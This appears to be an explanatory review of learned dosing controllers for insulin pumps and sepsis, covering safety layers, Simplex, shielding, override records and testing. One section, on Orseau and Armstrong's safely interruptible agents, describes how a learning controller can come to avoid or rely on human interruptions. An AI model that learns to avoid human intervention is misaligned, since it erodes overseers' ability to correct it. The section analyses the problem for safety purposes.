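(0.95 × 3) − (0.05 × 20) = +1.85 points

The new version looks better in a trial, but one user in twenty spends nearly five fewer hours a day in range. The manufacturer has to compare the versions person by person to find these users. Regulators are working out what evidence to require for such updates.

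Freezing the network prevents unexpected updates, but a network validated on a ten-year-old's data may fit the same child poorly three years later. The network could instead keep learning, but Kwon and colleagues point out that methods for adapting to new conditions often need a lot of interaction and may break safety limits while they learn.

Adaptive conventional controllers, such as those in Omnipod 5 and the iLet, also change after researchers test them. But they adapt only a few quantities, so designers can set a range for each one and show the user when it has changed, which they can't usefully do for thousands of network weights.

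### The operator can predict the controller

People can catch a wrong dose only if they have some idea of the right one. An anaesthetist can notice when the pump departs from the simple blood-pressure rule. Predictive controllers are harder to follow because each dose depends on a forecast that the user may not see. Even the designers of a learned policy may be unable to explain a particular dose. The FDA lists a lack of operational transparency among the hazards that automation can introduce.

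In some treatments, the result doesn't reveal the mistake either, because very sick patients can die after good treatment and survive after bad treatment. For example, doctors use intravenous fluids and vasopressors to treat the low blood pressure caused by sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to treatment recommendations from AI, describes the effect of these treatments on an individual patient as largely unknowable.

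A dose that surprises the clinician may be a mistake or the kind of improvement that justified using a learned model. Suppose 20 of every 100 doses surprise the clinician, and 2 of those 20 are wrong. Rejecting every surprising dose prevents the 2 errors but loses 18 good doses, while accepting them all lets the 2 errors through. To do better, the clinician needs a way to tell which surprising doses are wrong. An explanation helps only if it differs between the wrong doses and the good ones.

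In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical-care physicians chose from a grid of treatments that experts had scored for quality. The study compares how often they chose the best treatment with how often they would have done so by always agreeing with the AI. It also separates plans that the advice mentioned from neighbouring plans and from all others, which can show whether advice influences doctors who don't follow it exactly. A similar test for closed-loop devices would measure how often people stop wrong doses and how often they stop right ones.

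### Overrides leave the controller unchanged

A PID controller's equations don't change when someone overrides it and later switches it back on, but a model that learns from treatment records also learns from the override. Adaptive conventional systems have a mild version of this problem, since a user who often adds extra insulin raises the insulin totals that the system uses to set its next baseline.

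Records of rescues are especially misleading to learn from. Suppose a controller gives a child 3 units of insulin when 2 would have been enough. Glucose starts falling towards 50 mg/dL, a parent gives the child juice, and glucose settles at 110. How the engineers handle the record determines what a model learns from that night.

| What the engineers do | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| Keep the night, with no record of the juice | 3 units led to a good result |
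| Delete the night | Nothing about how this low began |
| Keep the night and record the juice | 3 units were too much, if the time and amount of juice are right |

Dutta and colleagues used data from a home trial of a pump that shut off insulin when it predicted low glucose, with 17 patients and 40 nights each. They discarded every night on which a patient needed carbohydrate to treat low glucose. This is understandable, because carbohydrate raises glucose in a way that a model of insulin alone can't explain. But it also removed the nights with the clearest information about what leads to dangerously low glucose.

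### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known treatment policy learned from hospital records is the AI Clinician, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. It sorted patients into 750 states and recommended one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. It was trained by reinforcement learning on old intensive-care records, with a reward when a patient survived and a penalty when one died. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the recommended doses.

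*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* cites an estimate that models of this kind could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%. That is a suspiciously large improvement to get from changing the doses of two familiar treatments.

The main problem is that sicker patients get more treatment. Take an invented group of 1,000 patients and a drug that has no effect at all:

| | Low dose | High dose | Mortality at either dose |
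|---|---|---|---|
| 800 moderately ill patients | 720 | 80 | 5% |
| 200 severely ill patients | 20 | 180 | 40% |

Of the 740 patients on the low dose, 44 die (5.9%), compared with 76 of the 260 on the high dose (29.2%). A policy that recommends the low dose to everybody would therefore appear to save lives, because patients whose treatment matched it died far less often. In this example, comparing patients of equal severity removes the apparent benefit. With real records, that works only if the records capture everything the doctors reacted to, such as how ill the patient looked.

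A doctor's corrections make the records harder to interpret. If a doctor starts with a low dose, sees the patient get worse and quickly increases it, the patient may survive because of the increase. Training on that record can attribute some of the survival to the low starting dose. Grouping the records into four-hour steps can also hide the order of events. If blood pressure falls in the first hour and the doctor raises the dose in the second, both appear in the same step, and the high dose seems to go with low pressure. The records describe treatment with a doctor ready to intervene, so they are weak evidence about what the same doses would do without one.

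Testing a new policy on old records is difficult as well. A standard method gives each patient a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's chance of choosing the doctor's dose ÷ doctors' usual chance of choosing it)

If the new policy always recommends a single dose in each state, a patient's weight drops to zero as soon as the doctor chooses a different dose. If doctors match the policy half the time, only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of patients still have a nonzero weight after ten steps, so roughly ten patients out of 10,000 would determine the result.

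Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used sepsis to illustrate such problems in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They warned that a policy can look better than it is because of the way researchers summarise a patient's history, the high variance of the estimates and hidden differences between patients. Some of them were also members of the AI Clinician team. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment.

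In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) give further details of the method and describe the system as showing how reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations from intensive-care data. That claim is reasonable if the recommendations are treated as ideas to test. Finding out whether the recommended doses save lives requires a trial that randomly assigns patients to them.

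### When a learner avoids or relies on interruption

A model that keeps learning in use could also change how it behaves around the people who interrupt it. This can happen if its reward depends on whether they step in, even if the model has no wish to avoid them.

Suppose an insulin policy earns 10 points for a night of tight control and 6 for a night of looser control. A nervous parent interrupts tight control on half of the nights, and an interrupted night earns only 1 point. Tight control is now worth

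(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 1) = 5.5 points

so the policy learns looser control, even if the parent's interruptions were unnecessary. The bias can also run the other way. If aggressive dosing earns 12 points because a parent always treats the lows in time, the policy learns to dose aggressively. Nothing in its experience reflects what would happen on a night when the parent was away.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) presents a mathematical framework in which an interruption temporarily forces the learner to follow a different policy. In the paper, a learner is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as though no interruptions would happen. It then has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

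Whether a learner has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of an action from the immediate reward and the value of what comes next:

Q-learning: reward + discount × value of the *best* next action

Sarsa: reward + discount × value of the next action *actually taken*

Suppose the best next action is worth 10 and a person forces one worth 2. With no immediate reward and no discounting, Q-learning records a value of 10 for the earlier action, while Sarsa records 2. Because Sarsa attributes the effect of the interruption to the earlier action, it will tend to avoid situations where people interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, including enough uninterrupted exploration. Sarsa is not, but it becomes safely interruptible if its update uses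 the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

The result applies only partly to medicine. It describes what happens after unlimited experience, and the proof for Q-learning uses a table of values, not a neural network. It also covers only interruptions that replace the learner's action. Pausing a pump does this by forcing a dose of zero, but giving a child juice changes the child's glucose and leaves the pump's action alone. Unless the engineers record the juice, the learner's data show only that glucose recovered after a large dose, so even a safely interruptible algorithm can come to depend on the juice.

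A learner that behaves as though nobody had interrupted also loses useful information, since people often step in because the dose was wrong. Designers could record the reason for each override and train only on those that a clinician has confirmed as corrections.

A model frozen before use can't learn to avoid or rely on the people who interrupt it, but it can keep behavior it learned in training. Suppose a simulator silently blocks insulin whenever glucose is below 70 mg/dL. A policy trained there never encounters the harm such a dose would cause, so it may keep requesting insulin at 60, which is dangerous if the finished pump lacks the block. The simulator used by Kwon and colleagues has such a block, but part of the reward depends on the forecast effect of the dose the policy proposed, which should still discourage dangerous requests.

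Freezing also protects only the current version. If the manufacturer trains the next version on records from the field, every pause, extra dose and glass of juice can influence it. The manufacturer then has the same problem as the AI Clinician's designers, and needs records that show who acted, when and why.

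## Can a simpler safety layer make a learned controller safe?

Engineers who can't verify a learned controller can put a smaller component, called a safety layer, between it and the insulin pump, and verify the layer instead. The layer checks each command and can reduce, replace or block it. If a network commands 1.5 units of insulin, the layer only has to work out whether that dose would be dangerous now, not why the network chose it. A good layer can stop many dangerous doses, but its guarantee depends on how accurate its model of the patient is. Clinical trials have tested such layers almost entirely with conventional controllers.

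### Fixed limits

The simplest layer is a short list of limits on the controller's commands. It might cap a single automatic dose at 1 unit, the total over any two hours at 4 units, and the rise from one command to the next at 0.2 units. The single-dose cap isn't enough by itself, because it would allow twelve 1-unit doses in an hour. For insulin, the limit on changes should apply only to increases, since a controller that has to lower the dose in small steps can't react quickly to falling glucose, but a norepinephrine pump needs limits on both increases and decreases.

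These limits are easy to check, and because they don't use the glucose reading, they still work when it is wrong. But a cap high enough for a large breakfast is far too high at 3 a.m. If each unit lowers someone's glucose by 50 mg/dL, a cap of 4 units allows a drop of 200 mg/dL.

Other rules do use the sensor. Kwon and colleagues built a safety layer for simulated patients from two features of commercial pumps. It limits doses according to the insulin on board, and when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, it blocks all mealtime and correction insulin and forces a rescue snack of, for example, 15 g of carbohydrate. But a real pump can't make a patient eat, and by the time glucose falls to 70, the insulin that lowered it is already in the body.

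### An insulin filter, worked through

A better rule looks at where glucose is heading. Take a user whose glucose is 160 mg/dL, with 1 unit on board. The filter assumes that each unit lowers glucose by 50 and must keep glucose above a floor of 80:

largest allowed dose = (glucose − floor) ÷ effect per unit − insulin on board

(160 − 80) ÷ 50 − 1 = 0.6 units

If the network commands 1.5 units, the filter cuts the dose to 0.6 units. Without the filter, glucose would fall toward 160 − (50 × 2.5) = 35 mg/dL.

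Now suppose the user has been for a long walk, and each unit actually lowers their glucose by 80. The filter still allows 0.6 units, and glucose heads for

160 − (80 × 1.6) = 32 mg/dL

The filter worked as designed, but the user may lose consciousness. A filter set for an effect of 80 would have allowed (160 − 80) ÷ 80 − 1 = 0 units.

| Effect the filter assumes | Dose allowed | Glucose heads for, if the true effect is 50 | Glucose heads for, if the true effect is 80 |
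|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg/dL per unit | 0.6 units | 80 | 32 |
| 80 mg/dL per unit | 0 units | 110 | 80 |

The cautious filter looks better in both columns, but it allows too little insulin when glucose is high. At 300 mg/dL, with 1 unit on board, a true effect of 50 mg/dL per unit and a target of 110, the user needs another 2.8 units. The cautious filter allows 1.75, so glucose would fall only to about 163. The filter will allow more in later cycles, as the first insulin acts and leaves the body, so the drawback is mainly extra hours of high glucose.

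The filter also doesn't account for food. If the user has just eaten a meal that will raise their glucose by 45 mg/dL, the network's original 1.5 units would have brought it to 160 + 45 − 125 = 80, exactly the floor. The filter would overrule a network that had correctly detected the meal, even though detecting meals may have been the reason for using a network.

### Simplex: taking over while recovery is still possible

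In the Simplex architecture, a trusted backup controller takes over completely when the main controller's command would be unsafe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The backup has to take over in time, just as the instructor has to brake while there is still room to stop.

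Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define that point precisely. A state is recoverable if the backup controller, taking over there, can keep the system safe from then on. One of their examples is a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s and maximum braking of 1.6 m/s², whose backup controller begins by stopping it:

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 0.8² ÷ 3.2 = 0.2 m

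Phan and colleagues add a safety distance of 0.2 m, plus 0.01 m for obstacles that stick out between the sensors' lines of sight. At top speed, the backup must therefore take over before the rover is within 0.41 m of an obstacle. A decision module simulates each command one step ahead and switches to the backup if the command would leave the rover in an unrecoverable state.

In the simulated artificial pancreas, the backup controller sets insulin to zero. In the filter example, the user's present state is recoverable because their glucose would move toward 110 with no more insulin. A dose of 1.5 units would make the state unrecoverable, so Simplex would deliver no insulin, whereas the filter delivered 0.6 units.

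The backup doesn't have to control glucose as well as the network does, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this as fundamental to the design. But zero insulin protects only against low glucose. A backup that also handled high glucose would be more useful but much harder to prove safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks avoided collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

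*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) says the main controller could be a human pilot instead of a machine, and gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system whose backup is a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre. A pump could check the doses its user requests in the same way, but this would have the drawbacks of overruling users described earlier.

The main controller also has to regain control at some point. In early versions of Simplex, it stayed off until someone switched it back on. In the design by Phan and colleagues, it resumes control when a simulation of the next ten steps shows no need to switch to the backup again, which prevents the system from switching back and forth.

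### Shielding: blocking actions that break a formal rule

A shield enforces a rule written in formal logic, such as "glucose never falls below 70". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to generate one automatically from the rule and a simplified model of the environment. In outline, the software:

1. divides all possible situations into a finite number of states, such as "glucose 80 to 100, falling, 1 unit on board"
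2. marks every state that breaks the rule
3. marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more
4. blocks, in each unmarked state, any action that could lead to a marked one.

The third step makes the shield act before anything has gone wrong. For example, it marks a state with glucose at 100 and 3 units of insulin on board, because even a dose of zero leads to low glucose from there.

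A shield works with any learning algorithm because it uses only the learner's inputs and outputs. Its main downside, according to the 2017 paper, is that somebody must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the knowledge existing shields require is seldom available in practice. Their shield accepts a range for each probability and guarantees safety under the worst case in that range. Suppose 0.5 units would cause a low between 1% and 4% of the time, and the rule allows at most 2%. The shield must use the 4% figure and block the dose, but more data might narrow the range enough to allow it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits every safe policy and no unsafe ones, provided the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

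Sensor noise is also a problem for ordinary shields, which class each action as safe or unsafe. A dose that is safe at a glucose level of 100 mg/dL may be unsafe at 90, and glucose sensors aren't accurate enough to distinguish the two reliably. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) instead uses the probability that an action is safe.

Most of this is still theory. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that shielding has had few applications even within reinforcement-learning research, and the toolkit it presents is for grid-based environments, which are much simpler than medical treatment.

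### Control barrier functions and predictive filters

A control barrier function limits how quickly the patient may approach danger. Designers choose a function *h* that measures the safety margin and is zero or positive whenever the patient is safe. The layer accepts a dose *u* only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

- *x* is the patient's state, here their glucose and insulin on board.
- *h*(*x*) is the safety margin in that state.
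- d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin would change if the pump delivered *u*.
- α is an increasing function that the designers choose, with α(0) = 0. A simple choice is a constant times *h*.

The inequality lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero, because the right-hand side is then zero too. A patient who starts out safe therefore stays safe if the model that predicts d*h*/d*t* is right and at least one available dose satisfies the inequality. The layer usually delivers the acceptable dose closest to the one the network commanded.

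The choice of *h* needs care with insulin. "Glucose minus 80" seems natural, but a new dose doesn't change glucose straight away, so the inequality couldn't distinguish a small dose from a huge one. It works better to count the insulin that hasn't acted yet:

*h* = glucose − (50 × insulin on board) − 80 = 160 − 50 − 80 = 30

For a controller that acts every five minutes, the condition becomes

*h* after the dose ≥ (1 − γ) × *h* before the dose

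where γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that one step may use up. A dose of *d* units uses 50*d*, so the largest allowed dose is 0.6γ. With γ = 1, this is the earlier filter, which allows all 0.6 units at once. With γ = 0.25, the layer allows 0.15 units now, about 0.11 at the next step, and less each time after that. The total still approaches 0.6, but the slower delivery gives the sensor time to show that glucose is falling faster than expected.

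A **predictive filter** uses a model of the patient instead of a formula for the margin. It simulates the proposed dose followed by the safest treatment available, which for preventing low glucose is no more insulin. If predicted glucose stays above the floor throughout, the filter allows the dose. If not, it looks for the nearest dose that passes.

The forecast has to run long enough to include the dose's full effect. Suppose only a fifth of the insulin has acted after 30 minutes. With 2.5 units in the body, a 30-minute forecast gives 160 − (0.2 × 125) = 135 mg/dL, which looks safe even though glucose is on course to fall to 35.

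### Monitors for uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

A layer can also check whether the learned model is likely to be right, and reduce the model's authority if it isn't. For example, engineers can train five networks on different samples of the data and compare their forecasts. If four predict a glucose of about 130 mg/dL and one predicts 90, the controller should be more cautious. But agreement is only weak evidence that the forecasts are right, because five networks trained only on data from people who were sitting down may all make the same mistake about the runner described earlier.

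Dutta and colleagues build uncertainty into the choice of dose. Their controller looks for a dose that keeps the lower bound of the glucose forecast above 70 mg/dL and the upper bound below 210. When the forecast is very uncertain, there may be no such dose. If the bounds with no insulin are 65 and 230, giving insulin lowers the upper bound but also pushes the lower bound further below 70. The designers have to decide in advance what the controller does in that case, and for insulin the lower bound should usually take priority.

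Conformal calibration sets the safety margin from past errors. Engineers run the network on data it didn't train on and find the error that only 5% of its forecasts exceed. If that error is 20 mg/dL, a forecast of 95 gets a lower bound of 75. The method requires few assumptions about the network, but future data must resemble the calibration data. That condition may fail during a fever or an unusually long run, when the user most needs a reliable margin.

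A novelty monitor tests for this directly by comparing the current situation with the training data. The Virginia team chose training data for its imitating networks using a measure of distance between recorded situations, and that measure would be a natural starting point. If the nearest training example were too far away, the pump could switch to a fallback mode. The monitor should compare whole situations, because each reading can be ordinary while the combination is new. For example, a glucose of 150 mg/dL, a fall of 3 mg/dL a minute and 4 units of insulin on board are each common, but they occur together much less often.

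Novel situations aren't always dangerous, so a novelty monitor's threshold is hard to set, and an oversensitive monitor could interrupt the controller as often as the false alarms described earlier. Few published studies seem to have tested these monitors in medical closed loops, so nobody knows how many dangerous doses they would prevent.

### Evidence from patients

The safety supervision module, developed for experimental insulin systems, has the most relevant clinical record. *From In- to Out-patient Artificial Pancreas Studies* (Del Favero, Magni and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the bottom layer of a modular system, where it can reduce any dose the controller requests. The module estimates the patient's metabolic state with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with each new measurement. It then predicts the risk of low blood glucose 30 to 45 minutes ahead and reduces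 insulin in proportion. For example, a 60% cut would reduce a request for 1.5 units to 0.6. *Historical Data Enhances Safety Supervision System Performance* (Hughes-Karvetski, Patek and colleagues, 2012) calls this kind of gradual reduction "brakes" and uses the patient's past glucose readings to improve it.

Two hospital studies compared the patients' usual pump treatment with closed-loop control that included the module. Each patient tried both in random order, following a 22-hour schedule with exercise, dinner and a night's sleep.

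- In 15 adults, a cautious rule-based controller increased the time that glucose was close to normal and significantly reduced lows. It corrected high glucose at most once an hour, aimed for 150 mg/dL and delivered only half of each calculated correction.
- In 12 patients, a model predictive controller also increased the time close to normal, without a significant increase in lows.

A physician and an engineer were present throughout. The researchers then ran five outpatient studies from 2011 to 2013, each with 2 to 20 adults. Only one study was randomised. The sessions lasted about 40 hours, and staff stayed nearby and followed the data remotely.

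These studies support the complete systems, but they can't show how much the module contributed, because no group used the same controller without it. The fall in lows in the first study could have come entirely from the cautious controller. Neither study used a learned controller.

Simpler layers have had far more use. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* mentions a system that people had used at home for more than 7,000 nights, which suspends insulin when it predicts low blood sugar. However, that system supervised a pump running at its programmed rate, which is much more predictable than a learned policy.

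PEPPER, a system that recommends insulin doses based on similar past cases and has its own safety features, comes closer to combining learning with a safety layer. Avari, Leal and colleagues (2021) found it safe, but it didn't improve glucose control compared with the comparison treatment. Participants felt they had more episodes of low blood glucose with PEPPER, although the measurements showed no difference. Since PEPPER only gives advice, users could also reject a bad dose, so the trial provides little evidence about how well a safety layer works alone.

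A trial that switched off the safety layer for half the patients would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead record both the dose the network commanded and the dose the pump delivered, then report how often the layer intervened and estimate what would have happened without it.

### Evidence from simulators

Most research that combines a learned insulin controller with a safety layer has used virtual patients. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained a network and put it in their Simplex system. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs, and the network retrained on its own unsafe commands while the backup was in charge. The backup never took over in the remaining 9,600 runs. When each network was tested alone from 1,000 starting points, the original reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

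That improvement is striking, but the conditions were ideal. The software knew the virtual patient's full state, and its safety check relied on an accurate model of that patient. Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real system for future work, though handling those differences would be the most important test for a real patient.

The controller TSODE, from Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, has several of the layers described above. Every three minutes it goes through these steps:

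1. A reinforcement-learning policy proposes a dose between 0 and 3 units, based on the glucose level and its trend, and the system adds insulin for scheduled or predicted meals.
2. A neural network forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes if the pump delivers that dose.
3. A conformal safety gate checks that the forecast glucose is high enough and isn't falling too fast. If the dose fails, the gate finds the largest dose that passes, or sets it to zero.
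4. Fixed rules apply further limits based on glucose, its trend, insulin on board and the time of night.

The team tested TSODE on virtual adults with a fixed meal schedule, using 30 days for learning and 14 for evaluation.

| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Mean glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed meal doses and background rate | 15.0% | 0.0% | 211.7 |
| PID | 77.6% | 21.8% | 98.5 |
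| Predictive control with reinforcement learning | 75.9% | 23.1% | 100.5 |
| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% | 123.8 |

TSODE caused far fewer lows than the two other automatic controllers, but glucose was still too low 8.8% of the time, or more than two hours a day. The usual clinical goal is below 4%. The comparison also favored TSODE. The PID controller was supposed to hold glucose near 120 mg/dL but averaged 98.5, which suggests poor tuning. The abstract gives TSODE's time in range as 87.9%, but the results and conclusion give 83.75%.

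The researchers also trained TSODE on two virtual adults and tested it on a third, where it achieved 88.9% time in range and 3.8% below 70. They compare this with a PID result of 75.1%, but that figure matches the result for one of the training patients. In their results for the third adult, PID achieved 89.3% in range and 10.0% below 70, so TSODE reduced lows but did not increase time in range.

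The safety gate has two weaknesses. It predicts only 30 minutes ahead, while insulin peaks after about 75. The system also bypasses it when glucose is high and rising, presumably to avoid blocking insulin the patient clearly needs. But a controller gives its largest doses at these times, and the resulting low may come two or three hours later. During the bypass, only the fixed rules protect against an overdose. The team didn't test TSODE with the gate switched off, so the results don't show how much the gate helped.

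In *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026), Singh, Basu and colleagues instead use a controller that isn't learned and needs no separate safety layer. They prove that it keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL if the patient's characteristics and meals stay within stated limits. In 300 three-day simulations with varied patients and meals, glucose never left that range.

Those simulations used the same three-variable model of the body as the proof. The team then tested the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 variables and six virtual patients. With three meals a day, time in range fell to 93.4%, with the rest above 180 and none below 70. That is a good result, but it is short of the 100% guaranteed by the proof, which held only for the simpler model. The proof also assumes that outside disturbances only raise glucose, as meals do, so it doesn't cover disturbances that lower it, such as exercise.

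Singh and colleagues also tested a PID controller with a barrier-function layer. Its time in range was 96.9% for one virtual patient and 98.5% for another who was three times as sensitive to insulin as the layer's model assumed. Neither patient had a low. This suggests that a layer can sometimes tolerate a large error in its model, but they did not test PID alone. The PID controller may have dosed gently enough to avoid lows without the layer.

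### When one fault misleads both the controller and the layer

A safety layer that uses the same sensor as the controller is less independent than it looks. Suppose the sensor in the filter example reads 160 mg/dL when the true value is 130. The filter still allows 0.6 units, and true glucose falls toward 50 mg/dL. Bequette (2014) notes in *Fault Detection and Safety in Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas Systems* that glucose sensors are prone to a variety of anomalies.

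Shared faults can cancel out most of the layer's apparent benefit. Say a controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 times, and the layer misses 1% of them. If the failures are independent, one command in 100,000 is dangerous and gets through. Now suppose a fifth of the dangerous commands come from sensor errors that always mislead the layer too:

0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.000208

That is about one in 4,800, roughly twenty times worse. Improving the layer's algorithm would hardly change the figure. A second sensor would help much more, as would a check that doesn't need the sensor, such as a cap on total insulin over several hours.

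Supporters of modular designs reply that several modules can share critical functions. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* argues that this redundancy lets the system keep its most important functions when a component fails. This is a good reason to use modules, but two modules that read the same faulty sensor can still make the same mistake.

### When intervention comes too late

A safety layer can do little about insulin that is already in the body. *Design of a Modular Safety System for the Artificial Pancreas* reports that the participant described earlier, who took extra insulin before a clinic session, had an episode of low blood sugar even though she took carbohydrate four times.

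This is a strong argument against layers that wait for glucose to reach 70, but a weaker one against Simplex, barrier functions and predictive filters, which are supposed to act before the dose goes in. They can do this only if they count all the insulin on board, including small doses that look harmless individually, because fifteen doses of 0.1 units have nearly the same eventual effect as a single dose of 1.5 units.

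But acting early makes the layer depend more on its forecast. If a unit of insulin could lower glucose by anywhere from 50 to 80 mg/dL, the glucose of the user in the filter example could already be heading for 80 mg/dL, so a layer that has to be sure a dose is safe can't allow any insulin. Norepinephrine is more forgiving because a late reduction can still undo much of an overdose, but its safety layer also has to guard against underdosing.

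### When the layer becomes the controller

The tested controller stays in charge only if the safety layer rarely intervenes. A layer that intervenes all the time gives the patient a treatment that nobody designed. Suppose a faulty network commands 1.5 units of insulin every five minutes. The filter cuts each dose to the largest one it allows, so it keeps steering the user towards the floor of 80 mg/dL. The designers chose 80 as a limit, but it has become the target, and any small error in the filter's model causes low blood glucose.

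The controller can also lose track of how much insulin the patient has received, as it can during manual control, if its input includes the 1.5 units it commanded instead of the 0.6 the pump delivered. *Design of the health monitoring system for the artificial pancreas* says that the safety system should engage only as needed and without positive feedback to the controller, which means its actions shouldn't cause the controller to make the problem worse.

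Engineers can avoid much of this by telling the controller what dose was actually delivered and by testing the controller and layer together. The device should also count how often the layer intervenes. Occasional cuts are expected, but if the layer has changed a third of the commands in the past hour, the controller is probably unsuited to the situation and the pump should switch to a fallback mode.

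### When the policy depends on the layer

A policy trained behind a safety layer may never learn to be safe without it, as in the earlier example of a simulator that silently blocks insulin. Phan and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum, a standard control problem of keeping a pole balanced. They trained some policies with a filter that replaced each unsafe action with a safe one, and the learning algorithm trained on the replacement. With the filter removed, these policies produced an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs, on average within the first 15 of 500 steps.

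The policies could not learn that their own choices were bad, because training continued as if they had chosen the safe actions. *Probabilistic Logic Shields* describes the same problem in shields that reject actions without informing the learner. Phan and colleagues had much better results when they recorded each unsafe proposal with a large penalty but didn't carry it out. Policies trained this way completed all 1,000 runs without an unsafe action.

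In the 2017 shielding paper's experiments, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones. A policy can still depend on its shield, performing well with it and badly without it. This dependence is not necessarily a problem if the product always includes the shield, but it becomes dangerous when the shield crashes or when an update loosens its limits without retraining the policy.

Manufacturers can check whether a policy depends on its safety layer by running the policy in a simulator with the layer switched off and counting the dangerous commands. If there are many, the policy should never control a pump without the layer, so a failure of the layer should also shut down automatic control.

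## How are override and fallback tested and regulated?

Before a learned controller treats people at home, it should pass tests in a simulator with its safety layer switched off. The manufacturer also has to show that the device detects when it has lost control, that its fallback is safe, and that users can take over. United States law requires some of this for insulin controllers, but most of what regulators have written about override and fallback is advice, and little of it deals with learned models.

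### A test case: the sensor fails silently

A sensor that keeps sending believable but wrong readings is a demanding test for both the device and its user. In a hypothetical example, a user's true glucose and sensor reading are both 160 mg/dL. The user has 2 units of insulin on board, each unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the insulin acts evenly over four hours. The reading then sticks at about 160, with enough random noise to evade a simple check for identical readings.

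A controller aiming for 110 wants (160 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1 unit on board. The user already has 2, so for two hours it gives only background insulin, and true glucose falls to 110. After that, less than 1 unit is on board and the reading still hasn't moved, so the controller starts topping up. By the fourth hour, the original 2 units have acted and another unit is on board. True glucose is at 60 or below, and heading for

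160 − (3 × 50) = 10 mg/dL or lower

With background insulin alone, glucose would have levelled off at 60. The machine can prevent the further fall to 10, but the user needs sugar to stay out of the low range altogether. The test therefore needs separate pass criteria for preventing that fall and for avoiding the low range.

| The machine passes if | The person passes if |
|---|---|
| It raises an alarm within 60 minutes, when true glucose is 135 | They do a finger-prick test instead of trusting the reading of 160 |
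| It shows the insulin on board and asks for a finger-prick reading | They take no extra insulin |
| It gives no correction insulin until a finger-prick confirms the sensor | They eat sugar before true glucose falls below 70, about 3.6 hours after the fault |
| It alerts a second person if nobody answers within 15 minutes | They replace the sensor before restarting automatic control |
| True glucose stays at 60 or above even if nobody ever answers | They tell the device about any insulin they injected |

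Testers should repeat the case with other amounts of insulin. With 4 units on board, true glucose would reach 70 in under two hours.

Tests of a faulty sensor also need a comparison run in which the sensor works and the user has eaten a snack. A snack that raised glucose by 25 mg/dL in the first hour would produce the same reading at 60 minutes as the faulty sensor, so the device can't distinguish the two cases using glucose alone. Asking for a finger-prick is the right response to both, but users will soon ignore a device that asks after every snack.

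### Tests without patients

**Analysis** takes few resources and can rule out whole classes of failure. FDA gives stability margins (how much extra delay or gain the loop tolerates) as an example method for linear processes. It asks manufacturers to explain why their method suits the device and how the fallback modes make up for the method's simplifying assumptions. Most neural networks aren't linear, but engineers can still analyse the ordinary code around them. In the test case, they could prove that the pump never exceeds the background rate after the alarm, but if the alarm depends on a learned forecast, they couldn't easily prove that it will sound.

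**Virtual patients** let engineers try far more situations than a clinic could. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a typical workflow: build a model of the body, vary its characteristics widely to create many synthetic patients, and test the controller on each. Ten insulin sensitivities, ten amounts of insulin on board, 24 starting hours and five sensor faults give

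10 × 10 × 24 × 5 = 12,000 runs

*A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* similarly argues for simulating automated fluid treatment because a few animal and clinical studies may not test a device broadly enough.

FDA generally expects the patient model used for evaluation to differ from the one used for design, and recommends checking the evaluation model against independent data. For a reinforcement-learning policy, the manufacturer should also keep at least one simulator out of training, although the simulators may still have the same gaps.

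Engineers can also simulate the user's response time. If virtual patients are harmed whenever the user takes more than 40 minutes, real users must respond within 40 minutes, but the simulation can't show whether they will.

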